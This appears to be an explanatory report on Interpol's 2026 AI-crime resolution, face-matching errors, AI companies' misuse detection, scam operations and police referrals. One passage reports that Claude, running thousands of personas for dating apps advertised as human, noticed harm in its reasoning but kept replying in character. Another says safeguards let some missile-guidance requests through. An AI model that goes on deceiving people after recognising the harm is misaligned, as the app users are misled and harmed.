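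Programs of this kind first find each face in a picture or video frame and cut it out. Video produces many near-duplicates. At 25 frames a second, a face on screen for 72 minutes would yield about 108,000 images. The 94 per cent reduction in Tunis is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though the work would have been very slow by hand, since comparing every image with every other would mean checking 5.8 billion pairs.

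To find duplicates, software typically turns each face into a list of numbers and groups the most similar lists. It can then keep the best picture from each group and discard any that are too dark, blurred or small, or that show the face from too far to one side.

Matching uses the same kind of list. The system compares a face from the propaganda with each face in the police records and gives every pair a similarity score. It returns the pairs that score above a threshold, or the closest few, as candidates for an officer to examine. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also more strangers who resemble them. Ageing, a new beard or a bad camera angle can lower the score of a true match.

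Police already had far too few usable pictures when Interpol's system was new. In 2016, Interpol had information on nearly 9,000 foreign terrorist fighters, but fewer than one profile in ten included biometric data or a picture sharp enough for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Interpol says lack of biometric data on terrorists a security vulnerability*. Interpol reported in an account of a maritime operation that its databases held details of more than 87,000 foreign terrorist fighters by 2022.

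### Why most alarms can be false

As with cloned voices, even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. If 500 of 100,000 images are relevant to an investigation, a tool that catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 475 relevant images and 995 irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 995 | 1,470 |
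| Not flagged | 25 | 98,505 | 98,530 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The tool classifies 99 per cent of the images correctly, but only about a third of the images it flags are relevant. It is still very useful for sorting. At a minute per image, officers would need about 25 hours to check the flagged images, compared with almost 1,700 hours for the whole set. If they checked only the flagged images, they would miss the 25 relevant ones that the tool did not flag. If they treated every flag as a finding, they would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

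Face matching has a further difficulty, because every search compares one face with the whole database:

expected false matches = faces searched × records in the database × false match rate

Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Searching for 6,362 faces among 87,000 records would take about 553 million comparisons and produce about 553 false matches. If there were also 126 true matches, fewer than one match in five would be correct. These are not estimates for Shams II, because Interpol's database also contains other people and many records may lack a usable photograph. But the example shows a drawback of larger databases, since doubling the number of records also doubles the number of false matches.

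The false match rate also differs between groups of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. With good-quality photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but the finding is relevant to an operation in which four of the 11 countries were in West or East Africa.

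AI-made propaganda may add another source of error. A generated newsreader's face belongs to nobody, but it can resemble someone in the database. Supporters could also put a real person's face on a fighter's body. The software would then match the face correctly, but police would identify the wrong person as the fighter.

### How reliable the human check is

Police respond to concerns about false matches by saying that the software only suggests candidates. Interpol says trained officers and analysts reviewed and verified the AI's output in Tunis, in line with its data rules. In the example above, five or six innocent people would remain on the list if officers rejected 99 per cent of the false matches, and about 55 if they rejected 90 per cent.

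Checking is hard because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists that a system had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. The value of Interpol's check therefore depends on how its officers were trained. Knowing how many candidates they rejected would also help outsiders judge the check, but the published accounts give only the number they accepted, 126.

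The best-known wrongful arrest shows how a human check can fail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the recording, but had not seen the theft in person, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. This added almost no independent evidence, because the software had already chosen him for his resemblance to the thief. Police held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based only on a face match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

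A second check works better if it uses different evidence. Interpol's Biometric Hub, which searches both faces and fingerprints, flagged the photograph of a smuggler wanted by another European country during border checks in the Adriatic region. Police arrested him, according to Security On Screen's *INTERPOL unveils new biometric screening tool*. Officers can fingerprint and question a suspect who is in front of them, but the people in a propaganda video may be thousands of kilometres away or dead, so investigators have to rely on travel records, witnesses or seized phones.

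### Collection, secrecy and political use

Interpol needs more records to find more people through its searches. Through Project First, it trains local officers to record the biometric data of prisoners convicted of terrorism-related offences, according to Interpol's *Identifying terrorist suspects*. Interpol stores the data in its databases, for example as Blue Notices, which ask members for more information about a person. The project also promotes moving from a "need to know" to a "need to share" culture. In Cameroon, officers recorded the biometric data of more than 500 inmates, according to Biometric Update's *Interpol program for fighting terrorism through biometrics deployed in Cameroon*.

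Collecting data only from convicted prisoners is a meaningful limit, but it doesn't protect people whom courts convict unjustly. In 2017 a military court in Cameroon sentenced Ahmed Abba, a Radio France Internationale journalist who had reported on Boko Haram, to ten years in prison on terrorism-related charges. An appeal court cut the sentence, and he was free by the end of that year. There is no sign that Interpol ever held his data, but his case shows how a reporter could end up in such a collection even if the software made no error.

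Shams II collected faces from propaganda as well as from police records, and most of those people had not been convicted of anything. The September release says "the data" from the operation is going into Interpol's databases, but not whether this means only the 126 matches or also the thousands of other faces. If it includes the other faces, a hostage or a passer-by could turn up as a candidate in later searches.

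Governments can also use face recognition against critics. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression, and accepted that the police had used face recognition. Glukhin had struggled to prove this because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition or tell him about it.

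The same kind of secrecy could make it harder for a defendant to contest a match from an operation such as Shams II. A defence lawyer would want to know the similarity score, who else was on the list of candidates and what the officer who approved the match had been told beforehand. Police have good reason to keep some methods secret during an investigation, but that reason is much weaker once they use a match in court.

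Political use is harder to prevent when countries disagree about who is a terrorist. Tajikistan, one of the 11 participants, declared its main opposition party a terrorist organisation in 2015. The faces in Shams II came from jihadist propaganda, so peaceful opponents are less likely to have been among the 126, and no published account suggests that any were. The risk would be greater if members used the same method on videos of demonstrations or opposition meetings, where the software would work equally well.

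### The guidance on responsible AI

Interpol has written advice on these problems with UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Their *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, sets out five principles for police forces to follow: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. It includes questionnaires to help a force judge whether it is ready to use AI and what could go wrong with a particular system.

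In face matching, the principle of human autonomy requires an officer with the time and training to reject the software's suggestion. To meet the fairness principle, a force would need to measure false matches separately for different groups, using pictures of the same poor quality as those it searches with. Minimising harm might mean deleting bystanders' faces, and good governance would include keeping a record of each search so that a court or regulator can examine it later.

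The toolkit is voluntary, and neither Interpol nor UNICRI penalizes a force for ignoring it. Each force also answers the questionnaires about its own systems, so it can underestimate or overlook a risk. Publishing more detailed results from each operation would make such mistakes easier to find. For Rapidstrike, those details would include how many honest sites were reported by mistake and how long providers took to act. For Shams II, the most useful additions would be how many candidates officers rejected and how many accepted matches later proved wrong.

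## What AI companies can detect and stop

Police usually learn about a fraud after the victim has paid, but a company that runs a chatbot may receive the scammer's message before the victim does. This is one reason to involve AI developers, as Interpol's resolution recommends. It is difficult, though, to recognise a crime in what a user types.

### What a company can see

Every prompt, uploaded file and reply passes through the company's servers. The company also records users' connection times, internet addresses and contact details, along with payment details for paying customers. These records help investigators connect accounts. If 50 accounts share a payment card and send nearly identical instructions, one group probably controls them all, even if each account looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which investigators found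 a second group of accounts through infrastructure it shared with the first.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so Anthropic uses software to summarise them and look for patterns. Anthropic found the cases it disclosed in 2025 by combining this method with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and potentially dangerous.

Some business customers have agreements under which the company does not keep their conversations. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot search past conversations for a pattern. The company also sees only part of the crime. It may have a love letter written for a scam without knowing whether anyone received it or sent money.

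### From automatic flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems use classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching to scan what users write and how they behave. When they flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and any relevant earlier activity. Software can detect a violent sentence but may not detect whether it comes from a novel. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on.

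For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a few cases further and assess the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

Anthropic also takes leads from partners and public sources, and tries to identify who is behind the activity, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Outside leads matter because a company may not recognise a scam from its own records. One OpenAI investigation started when scammers happened to text an OpenAI investigator.

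A ban does little to stop a group that can quickly open new accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave biology researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and the operator returned within days. Bans work better if the company can recognise the same group when it returns.

### Scam centres and dating apps

OpenAI's most detailed 2026 case, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a lead from WhatsApp. The ChatGPT accounts involved very likely belonged to a network in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet, a city on the Thai border. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police to demand fines. They used ChatGPT to translate messages, write for false personas, and make images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

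They also used it to run the office, including to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Such records could help police find trafficking victims and identify their managers. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify mentions of people losing thousands of dollars. It did not publish the number of accounts it banned.

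An earlier OpenAI report, from February, described a scam targeting Indonesian men. According to *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), a repost of a Reuters summary, the scammers used ChatGPT to advertise a fake dating service, then pressed men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought the scammers probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other accounts posed as law firms and American law enforcement to target people who had already lost money to fraud.

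A case in Anthropic's September report goes further than anything the scam centre insiders described. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to write messages for about three quarters of the profiles. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

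The studio limited how much users could chat and charged them for more. It paid real people to run the other profiles, make live video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Scam centres hire people to appear on camera for the same reason.

The case shows that a model can keep up romantic conversations with thousands of people at once, but not that it can persuade someone to hand over their savings, because the apps sold small refills and Anthropic published no figure for losses. Claude did little to stop the scheme. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still replied in character.

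### What the companies publish

Companies choose which cases to disclose. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so these cases do not show how common AI-run dating scams are. Companies also cannot report gangs they never noticed, and they have more to gain from publicising the gangs they caught than their own failures.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The true ratio may be lower, because OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises. Even an accurate ratio would not show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because one correct warning can save someone's pension while most scam messages earn nothing.

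Google's 2026 reports concentrate on hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' shift to "industrial-scale" use of generative AI. Google bases this on activity in its Gemini model, break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigates, and other research, so it can see some attacks that used other companies' models. Google also reported the first case it had found of an attacker with a method, probably developed using AI, for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the method widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented that.

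Extremist users are largely missing from these reports. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas of harm, none of which is terrorism or extremism. The closest case is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

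Police and researchers have documented several extremists who used chatbots, so this gap in the reports doesn't mean that few do. OpenAI plans to publish a separate report on preventing violence, the Community Safety Report, in early 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a ban cannot reach

A company can cut off access only to the models it runs. In another of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on a local model, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's programming help but left the platform working. A scam gang that lost its accounts with AI companies could likewise keep using a chatbot that runs on its own computers.

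Resold access causes a different problem because the AI company sees the reseller's account, which mixes requests from unrelated customers. One reseller that Anthropic found served more than a dozen customers. The dating app studio bought its access through resellers too. Banning a reseller cuts off all its customers, but a criminal among them can look for another reseller.

Many requests from scammers look harmless. OpenAI found in 2025 that most of the scammers it banned used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. A request to put "I thought of you this morning" into Portuguese looks the same whether it comes from someone in love or someone working in a scam centre. In the dating app case, the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. A model that refused all such requests would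 also refuse many honest users. Patterns across requests reveal more, such as one account writing love messages to 80 people under 12 names.

This probably affects which criminals the companies catch. Of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse, 67.3 per cent had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Such tools may be common among hackers, but they are also easier to recognise than a translated email.

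Criminals also seldom keep their activity on one platform, and they sometimes use more than one AI model, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). In the dating app case, Claude held the conversations, a second company's model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model edited pictures. Each company saw only its own part until Anthropic shared its findings with the others. Anthropic also gave Apple and Google details of the apps, which the studio had designed to get past their reviews.

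Bans still have some use despite these limits. Scam centre workers relied on ChatGPT, and their managers had forbidden Chinese models. A gang that loses its preferred service may have to accept worse translations, buy computers or pay a reseller, all of which reduce its profit. Companies could show how much difference bans make by publishing how soon banned groups return and how active they are afterwards.

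### When to tell the police about a user

People disagree about whether companies should report users who write about violence and may never act on it, but few object when a company reports a scam gang.

OpenAI's systems flagged the account of the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and safety staff recommended telling the Canadian authorities, according to AI Governance Lead (2026), a newsletter that draws on other reports. OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the town in April 2026, and victims' families are suing the company in California.

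The flag came at least six months before the attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes OpenAI's 2025 rule that a reviewer could report a user who was an imminent threat to others. A threat can be serious without being imminent, so this requirement can determine whether a user is reported. OpenAI still requires an imminent risk, but in April 2026 it described its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a date.

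OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, the number of users reviewers considered reporting, or the results of police inquiries, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few.

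Anthropic's report *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* describes a Claude user who wrote in August that he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police. He said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. He had written on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday, which would have been too late if he had acted that weekend.

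In late September a woman in Florida told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and said a day later that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge, according to The Next Web's *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (2026). She later said she uses AI like a diary. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, but the company has not published the threshold its reviewers apply.

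People who favour early reporting can argue that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. The police can check whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, and a visit may be enough to stop a plan. In Florida, the company could not tell from the chat whether the woman was serious, which is an argument for letting someone with more information find out.

Privacy is one argument against reporting users to the police, because many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they have no intention of acting on. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill, even if the police find nothing. People who fear being reported may stop asking for help or switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can notice warning signs. AI companies also have users in countries where the police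 treat peaceful opposition as extremism.

The disagreement is partly about how many harmless people a company should report to reach one more attacker. Suppose reviewers flag 10,000 users in a year, 20 of whom would go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 users, including 8 of the attackers. Under a looser rule, it reports 5,000, including 18 of the attackers. The company then reaches ten more attackers but also reports 4,790 more harmless people, or 479 for each extra attacker. That may be acceptable if a report leads to a short conversation with an officer, but much less so if it leads to an armed raid. Nobody can estimate the real numbers unless companies publish far more about their referrals.

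OpenAI has also introduced steps that do not involve the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence. It has also planned a feature that lets adults name a trusted person whom OpenAI can contact if they may need support. A relative may calm someone whom a police visit would frighten, but may also miss a real danger.

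Police can also ask a company for data. OpenAI received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, 146 of them for content such as conversations, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the previous six months it received 309, and its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests in that period, but only 1 of 10 emergency requests. Police requests usually go through a legal process, which protects users better than a company's own judgement, but they help only if the police already suspect someone.

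American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The material itself is illegal, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do. A duty to report planned violence would require that prediction, and a company that faced fines for missing an attacker would probably report far more people.

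The first test may be Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out. Those details include when a protocol would require a call to the police.

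In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). By then, media reports had suggested that ChatGPT coached the attacker. A duty to report users would not address the chatbot's answers.

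### What other companies see

In a 2025 case, WhatsApp and OpenAI each saw only part of a scam. Scammers invited people to WhatsApp groups in which an "investment expert" chatted with several apparently satisfied investors. WhatsApp could see half a dozen accounts talking, while OpenAI could see that the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming a competitor for false reports.

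Phone companies and banks see other stages of a fraud.

| Company | Possible warning sign | What it usually cannot see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | One user writes as many different people | Whether a victim paid | Refuse requests, close accounts |
| Messaging platform | A new account contacts hundreds of strangers | The text of encrypted messages | Ban accounts and groups, warn recipients |
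| Phone company | One number makes thousands of short calls | What the caller says | Block calls or numbers |
| Bank | Many strangers suddenly pay the same account | The story that persuaded them | Delay or refuse payments |

Each sign has innocent explanations. A novelist writes in the voices of many people, and a charity receives money from strangers after a disaster. Together, though, the signs can be strong evidence of a scam. If one account holder in 1,000 is a scammer, and each of three signs is 20 times as common among scammers as among everyone else, someone who shows one sign has about a 2 per cent chance of being a scammer. With two signs the chance is 29 per cent, and with all three it is 89 per cent. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If honest people who show one sign often show the others, the combined evidence is weaker.

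To combine signs, companies need a detail that identifies the same person or group in each set of records, such as a phone number, web address or bank account. Privacy and banking laws limit what they may share. Mistakes can also spread with the data. If a bank and a messaging platform both act on an AI company's false alarm, an innocent person could lose access to both their money and their contacts, and may not know which company to appeal to.

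## What the resolution asks for and what members can deliver

An AI company can ban a scam gang, but arresting its members is up to the police, who are often in a different country from both the company and the victims. The resolution of 3 December 2026 is meant to improve cooperation between them but leaves nearly all of the work to national governments.

### The recommendations

The resolution recommends that members enforce the law jointly, share intelligence, work with AI developers and, with Interpol's support, build up the technical and organisational capacity of their police units, according to the Xinhua round-up by 奚 and 肖. This is a news summary, so the resolution's own wording may be stronger or weaker than "recommend".

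Most police forces already do some of this, so countries can easily claim compliance. A country could join one operation, send two officers on a course and say it had followed the resolution. Neither 奚 and 肖 nor Legal Daily mentions funding, a deadline or a duty to report back. A stricter resolution might have required each national bureau to answer urgent fraud requests within 24 hours and publish how often it did.

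The delegates, mostly police chiefs and other senior officials, control only part of what the resolution recommends. A police chief can assign officers to a joint operation, but new forensic equipment needs money from a finance ministry, and sharing bank or telephone records may need a change in the law. AI companies are not members of Interpol, so a government that wants more help from them has to persuade them or pass a law.

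### The vote

Members adopted the resolution by 106 votes to one, according to Adam, a weak source that does not name the country that voted against it. The Xinhua and Legal Daily reports mention the adoption but give no vote count.

The count looks plausible given earlier votes. The table compares it with the votes on INTERPOL's *Driving investigative responses to better prevent the impact of terrorism* (2024) and on three resolutions from 2025: *Apoyo a la ratificación y la aplicación de la Convención* (INTERPOL, 2025), which supports the UN cybercrime convention, one on the Silver Notice pilot (INTERPOL, 2025), and one on data rules (INTERPOL, 2025). The attendance figures for those two years come from INTERPOL and its *Together Against Crime*.

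| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Countries attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 2024 | 119 | 0 | 2 | 179 |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2025 | 134 | 0 | 5 | 179 |
| Silver Notice pilot, 2025 | 127 | 0 | 4 | 179 |
| Data rules, 2025 | 127 | 0 | 2 | 179 |
| AI, 2026 (unconfirmed) | 106 | 1 | not known | about 160 |

If Adam's count is right, some 53 of the countries in Hong Kong voted neither for nor against. This is in line with the earlier votes, in which between 40 and 58 of the countries attending abstained or did not vote, so it is no sign of a protest. Some delegations may have been out of the room, and countries that owe Interpol money can lose their vote. The single vote against is more unusual, since no country opposed any of the other four.

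### How far a resolution binds members

Article 9 of Interpol's constitution obliges members to do all within their power to carry out the Assembly's decisions, "in so far as is compatible with their own obligations". Article 31, which INTERPOL (2025) cites in a resolution on its legal immunities, requires them to make every effort their national laws allow to take part in Interpol's work. Both articles require only effort, and each country judges its own. If a country's police need a court order to hand over bank records, they still need one after the vote. Interpol has no court to rule against a member and cannot fine one.

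Interpol uses a treaty when it wants firmer commitments. INTERPOL's *Resolution No. 1* (2025) adopted an agreement on privileges and immunities and opened it for countries to sign and ratify. A country takes on duties under international law by ratifying the agreement, but not by voting for a recommendation on AI.

The 2024 terrorism resolution shows how much freedom a resolution can leave members. It has no budget or dates, and it "urges" members to continue issuing notices, share more information and run operations that screen travellers for suspects. It urges them only to "consider" systematically collecting fingerprints, facial images and DNA, within their national laws. A government that considered this and decided against it would still have complied with the clause.

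A recommendation can still help someone who already wants to act. The head of a cybercrime unit who needs money for forensic tools can remind the finance ministry that the country's delegation voted for stronger units. Interpol's secretariat can also cite the vote when it asks governments to fund a project.

### What came of earlier resolutions

The Silver Notice has the clearest record of results. The Assembly approved the pilot in 2023, and in November 2025 it told an expert group to deliver the complete results and any recommendations to the next session, in Hong Kong. Bodies that answer to the Assembly did the work, and they had a deadline, but going from a decision to a permanent tool still took three years, which is a long time compared with how quickly AI changes.

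The 2025 resolution on scam centres relied much more on national police. South Korea proposed it, and the recommendations listed in INTERPOL (2025) include sharing intelligence in real time, running joint operations, going after the gangs' money and agreeing on emergency procedures to find, rescue and repatriate victims. Interpol had first alerted members to the gangs' recruitment methods three years earlier, in a 2022 Purple Notice, which describes how criminals operate. In 2023 it issued an Orange Notice, which warns of a serious and imminent threat.

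About four months after the vote, Interpol announced Operation Shadow Storm, a task force against scam centres. Interpol says the task force aims to identify leaders who hide behind intermediaries and shell companies, and that Britain's Home Office funds it. According to the CADE Project's *INTERPOL launches global task force to combat financial fraud* (2026), it will concentrate on Southeast Asia first. The task force fits the resolution well, but it exists because one government chose to pay for it.

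The resolution did not prompt the best-known raids, since the crackdown in Cambodia and the raid on KK Park in Myanmar both began before the vote in late November 2025. Operation Shams II, the 2026 search of jihadist propaganda for known faces, was the kind of work the 2024 terrorism resolution recommends, but it is hard to credit that resolution with the operation because Interpol had been running face searches since 2016.

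Red Notice Monitor, a blog that follows Interpol's legal affairs, attributes some of this vagueness to the need for broad agreement. Its post *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly closes with vital election outcome* criticises Interpol's strategic documents for including virtually everything, and notes that one has 17 priorities. The AI resolution is open to the same objection. Almost every country can support better cooperation on fraud, hacking and terrorism because the text does not require them to decide which to tackle first.

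### From a police station to a notice

Sharing more intelligence, as recommended, depends on a long chain of people. In a hypothetical case, an accountant in Madrid hears her director's cloned voice on the phone and sends €200,000 to a bank account in Malaysia.

1. She tells her local police, who pass the account number and the time of the payment to a national fraud unit.
2. Spain's national central bureau sends a request to the Malaysian bureau over I-24/7, Interpol's secure communications network. For a recent payment it can use I-GRIP, a channel that Interpol set up in 2022 for urgent requests to stop a transfer.
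3. The Malaysian bureau contacts the police unit responsible, which asks the bank to hold the money. Malaysian law determines whether the bank may do so and for how long.
4. The police find that most of the money has gone and that the account belongs to a mule. Spanish investigators eventually identify the organiser, who seems to own property abroad.
5. Spain asks for a Silver Notice. Interpol's secretariat checks the request against its rules and sends the notice to other members, one of which reports that the organiser owns a flat there.
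6. Spain sends that country a separate legal request to freeze or confiscate the flat, and a court there decides.

Spain could also send a diffusion, which goes directly from its bureau to the countries it selects. If a Spanish judge issues an arrest warrant for the organiser, Spain can also request a Red Notice, which is not an international arrest warrant.

The Silver Notice is useful in the fifth step, when investigators know whose wealth they are looking for. It lets members ask for information on assets linked to a person's crimes, including fraud, corruption and drug trafficking, according to INTERPOL (2026). Members published more than 300 Silver Notices and Diffusions during the two-year pilot, concerning assets worth $2.5 billion, Media OutReach Newswire reports. That averages about $8 million per notice or diffusion. The total covers assets that police were investigating and does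 not show how much they seized or returned to victims.

The permanent notice will not help most fraud victims as much as Chan Hak-kan, a Hong Kong legislator, suggested when he told Xinhua that it would greatly improve their chances of recovering money moved abroad. Hong Kong alone records tens of thousands of frauds each year, far more than a few hundred notices can cover, and police can use a notice to request information but not to freeze assets. Notices are better suited to pursuing the leaders of large gangs, whose houses and companies stay in one place long enough for police to find them.

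I-GRIP can help much sooner. In July 2024 a commodity firm in Singapore paid $42.3 million to a fraudster who had emailed the firm posing as a supplier. The firm discovered the fraud four days later, and Singapore's police used I-GRIP to contact Timor-Leste, where the money had gone. Two days after that, they learned that the authorities there had found and held $39 million.

### Delay, capacity and distrust

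The Singapore firm was lucky that the money stayed where it was, because many gangs move it on within hours. Suppose half the money remaining in an account leaves every six hours, and the bank can hold only what is still there when it receives the request.

| Time from payment to hold | Left of €200,000 |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | €100,000 |
| 12 hours | €50,000 |
| 24 hours | €12,500 |
| 48 hours | about €780 |

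If the 24 hours consist of 10 before the victim realises, 6 at the police station, 6 at the two national bureaus and 2 at the bank, bureaus that passed on requests instantly would double the amount saved, from €12,500 to €25,000, but most of the money would still be gone. Faster international channels therefore do much more good if victims report quickly and local police know what to do with the report.

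Interpol has some tools that could shorten the police's part. Its Nexus messaging platform uses AI to put police information into a clearer format, and an AI assistant called AVA translates and summarises long material, according to Security on Screen's *INTERPOL conference unites police leaders to address global security priorities*. These tools help an officer read a request in a foreign language, but they don't help when nobody is on duty or a bank needs a court order.

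Countries also differ in how well they can respond, and one slow country can delay a whole chain of requests. If money passes through three countries and each has a 70 per cent chance of answering in time, the chance that all three do is 34 per cent. In Interpol's African survey, nearly all agencies lacked enough forensic tools, so even a willing force may be unable to examine a seized phone. The revised quality standards for national bureaus could help if they lead weak bureaus to improve.

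Distrust is harder to fix with training or equipment. Interpol's rules let a country restrict which other members can see the data it supplies, and countries can have sensible reasons to do so. Gangs in Southeast Asia have paid bribes to protect their compounds, so a message that gives a compound's address could reach an officer who warns the owner. A police force may also worry that if it supplies a name, another government will use it to find a dissident. If many countries hold back information, a search of Interpol's databases will miss information that some member already has.

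Clear rules on data can make countries more willing to share it. On 2 December the Assembly approved a cooperation agreement with the European Union, which covers work with the EU's border agency, its bodies for prosecutors and Europol. The agreement sets strict conditions for collecting, processing and using personal data, according to INTERPOL (2026). It may do more than the AI resolution for the exchange of information in Europe, because it creates a legal framework for that exchange.

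### Misuse against political opponents

Some governments have used Interpol to pursue critics abroad, often by accusing them of terrorism. Tajikistan, which took part in Shams II, obtained a Red Notice against Muhiddin Kabiri, the exiled leader of an opposition party it had declared a terrorist organisation. Interpol deleted the notice in 2018.

Interpol may cancel a notice too late to protect the person it names. In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, at Casablanca airport on a Red Notice that China had requested on terrorism charges. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but a Moroccan court still approved his extradition, and Morocco held him until February 2025.

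Fraud charges can be harder to recognise as political than an accusation of "inciting hatred against the state". A claim that a businessman cheated investors looks like ordinary crime, and Interpol's staff see mainly the evidence that the requesting country sends. Governments may also be able to present political charges as AI-enabled crime, because the term is so loose. A government could describe a satirical deepfake of its president as cybercrime, or a critic's AI-edited video as terrorist propaganda. There is no evidence yet that a government has used the resolution in this way.

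Interpol's main answer is Article 3 of its constitution, which bars it from activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. When a case has both political and ordinary criminal elements, Interpol weighs which predominate. Since 2016, a specialised task force has reviewed Red Notice requests before publication. The secretariat also checks Silver Notices against Interpol's rules, including the ban on political cases.

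Interpol can also restrict a country's access. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it required the Russian bureau to send diffusions through the secretariat instead of directly to other members. This added a check without ending cooperation on ordinary crime. Interpol usually tries to balance oversight and cooperation in this way.

People who believe that Interpol holds improper data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, an independent body that can order Interpol to correct or delete data. Most Red Notices are not public, so some people learn of theirs only at a border. The commission should normally decide on a deletion request within nine months of accepting it, but a favorable decision does little for someone who has lost a job or been jailed in the meantime. Its decisions bind Interpol, but they do not free prisoners or erase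 copies that national police have already made.

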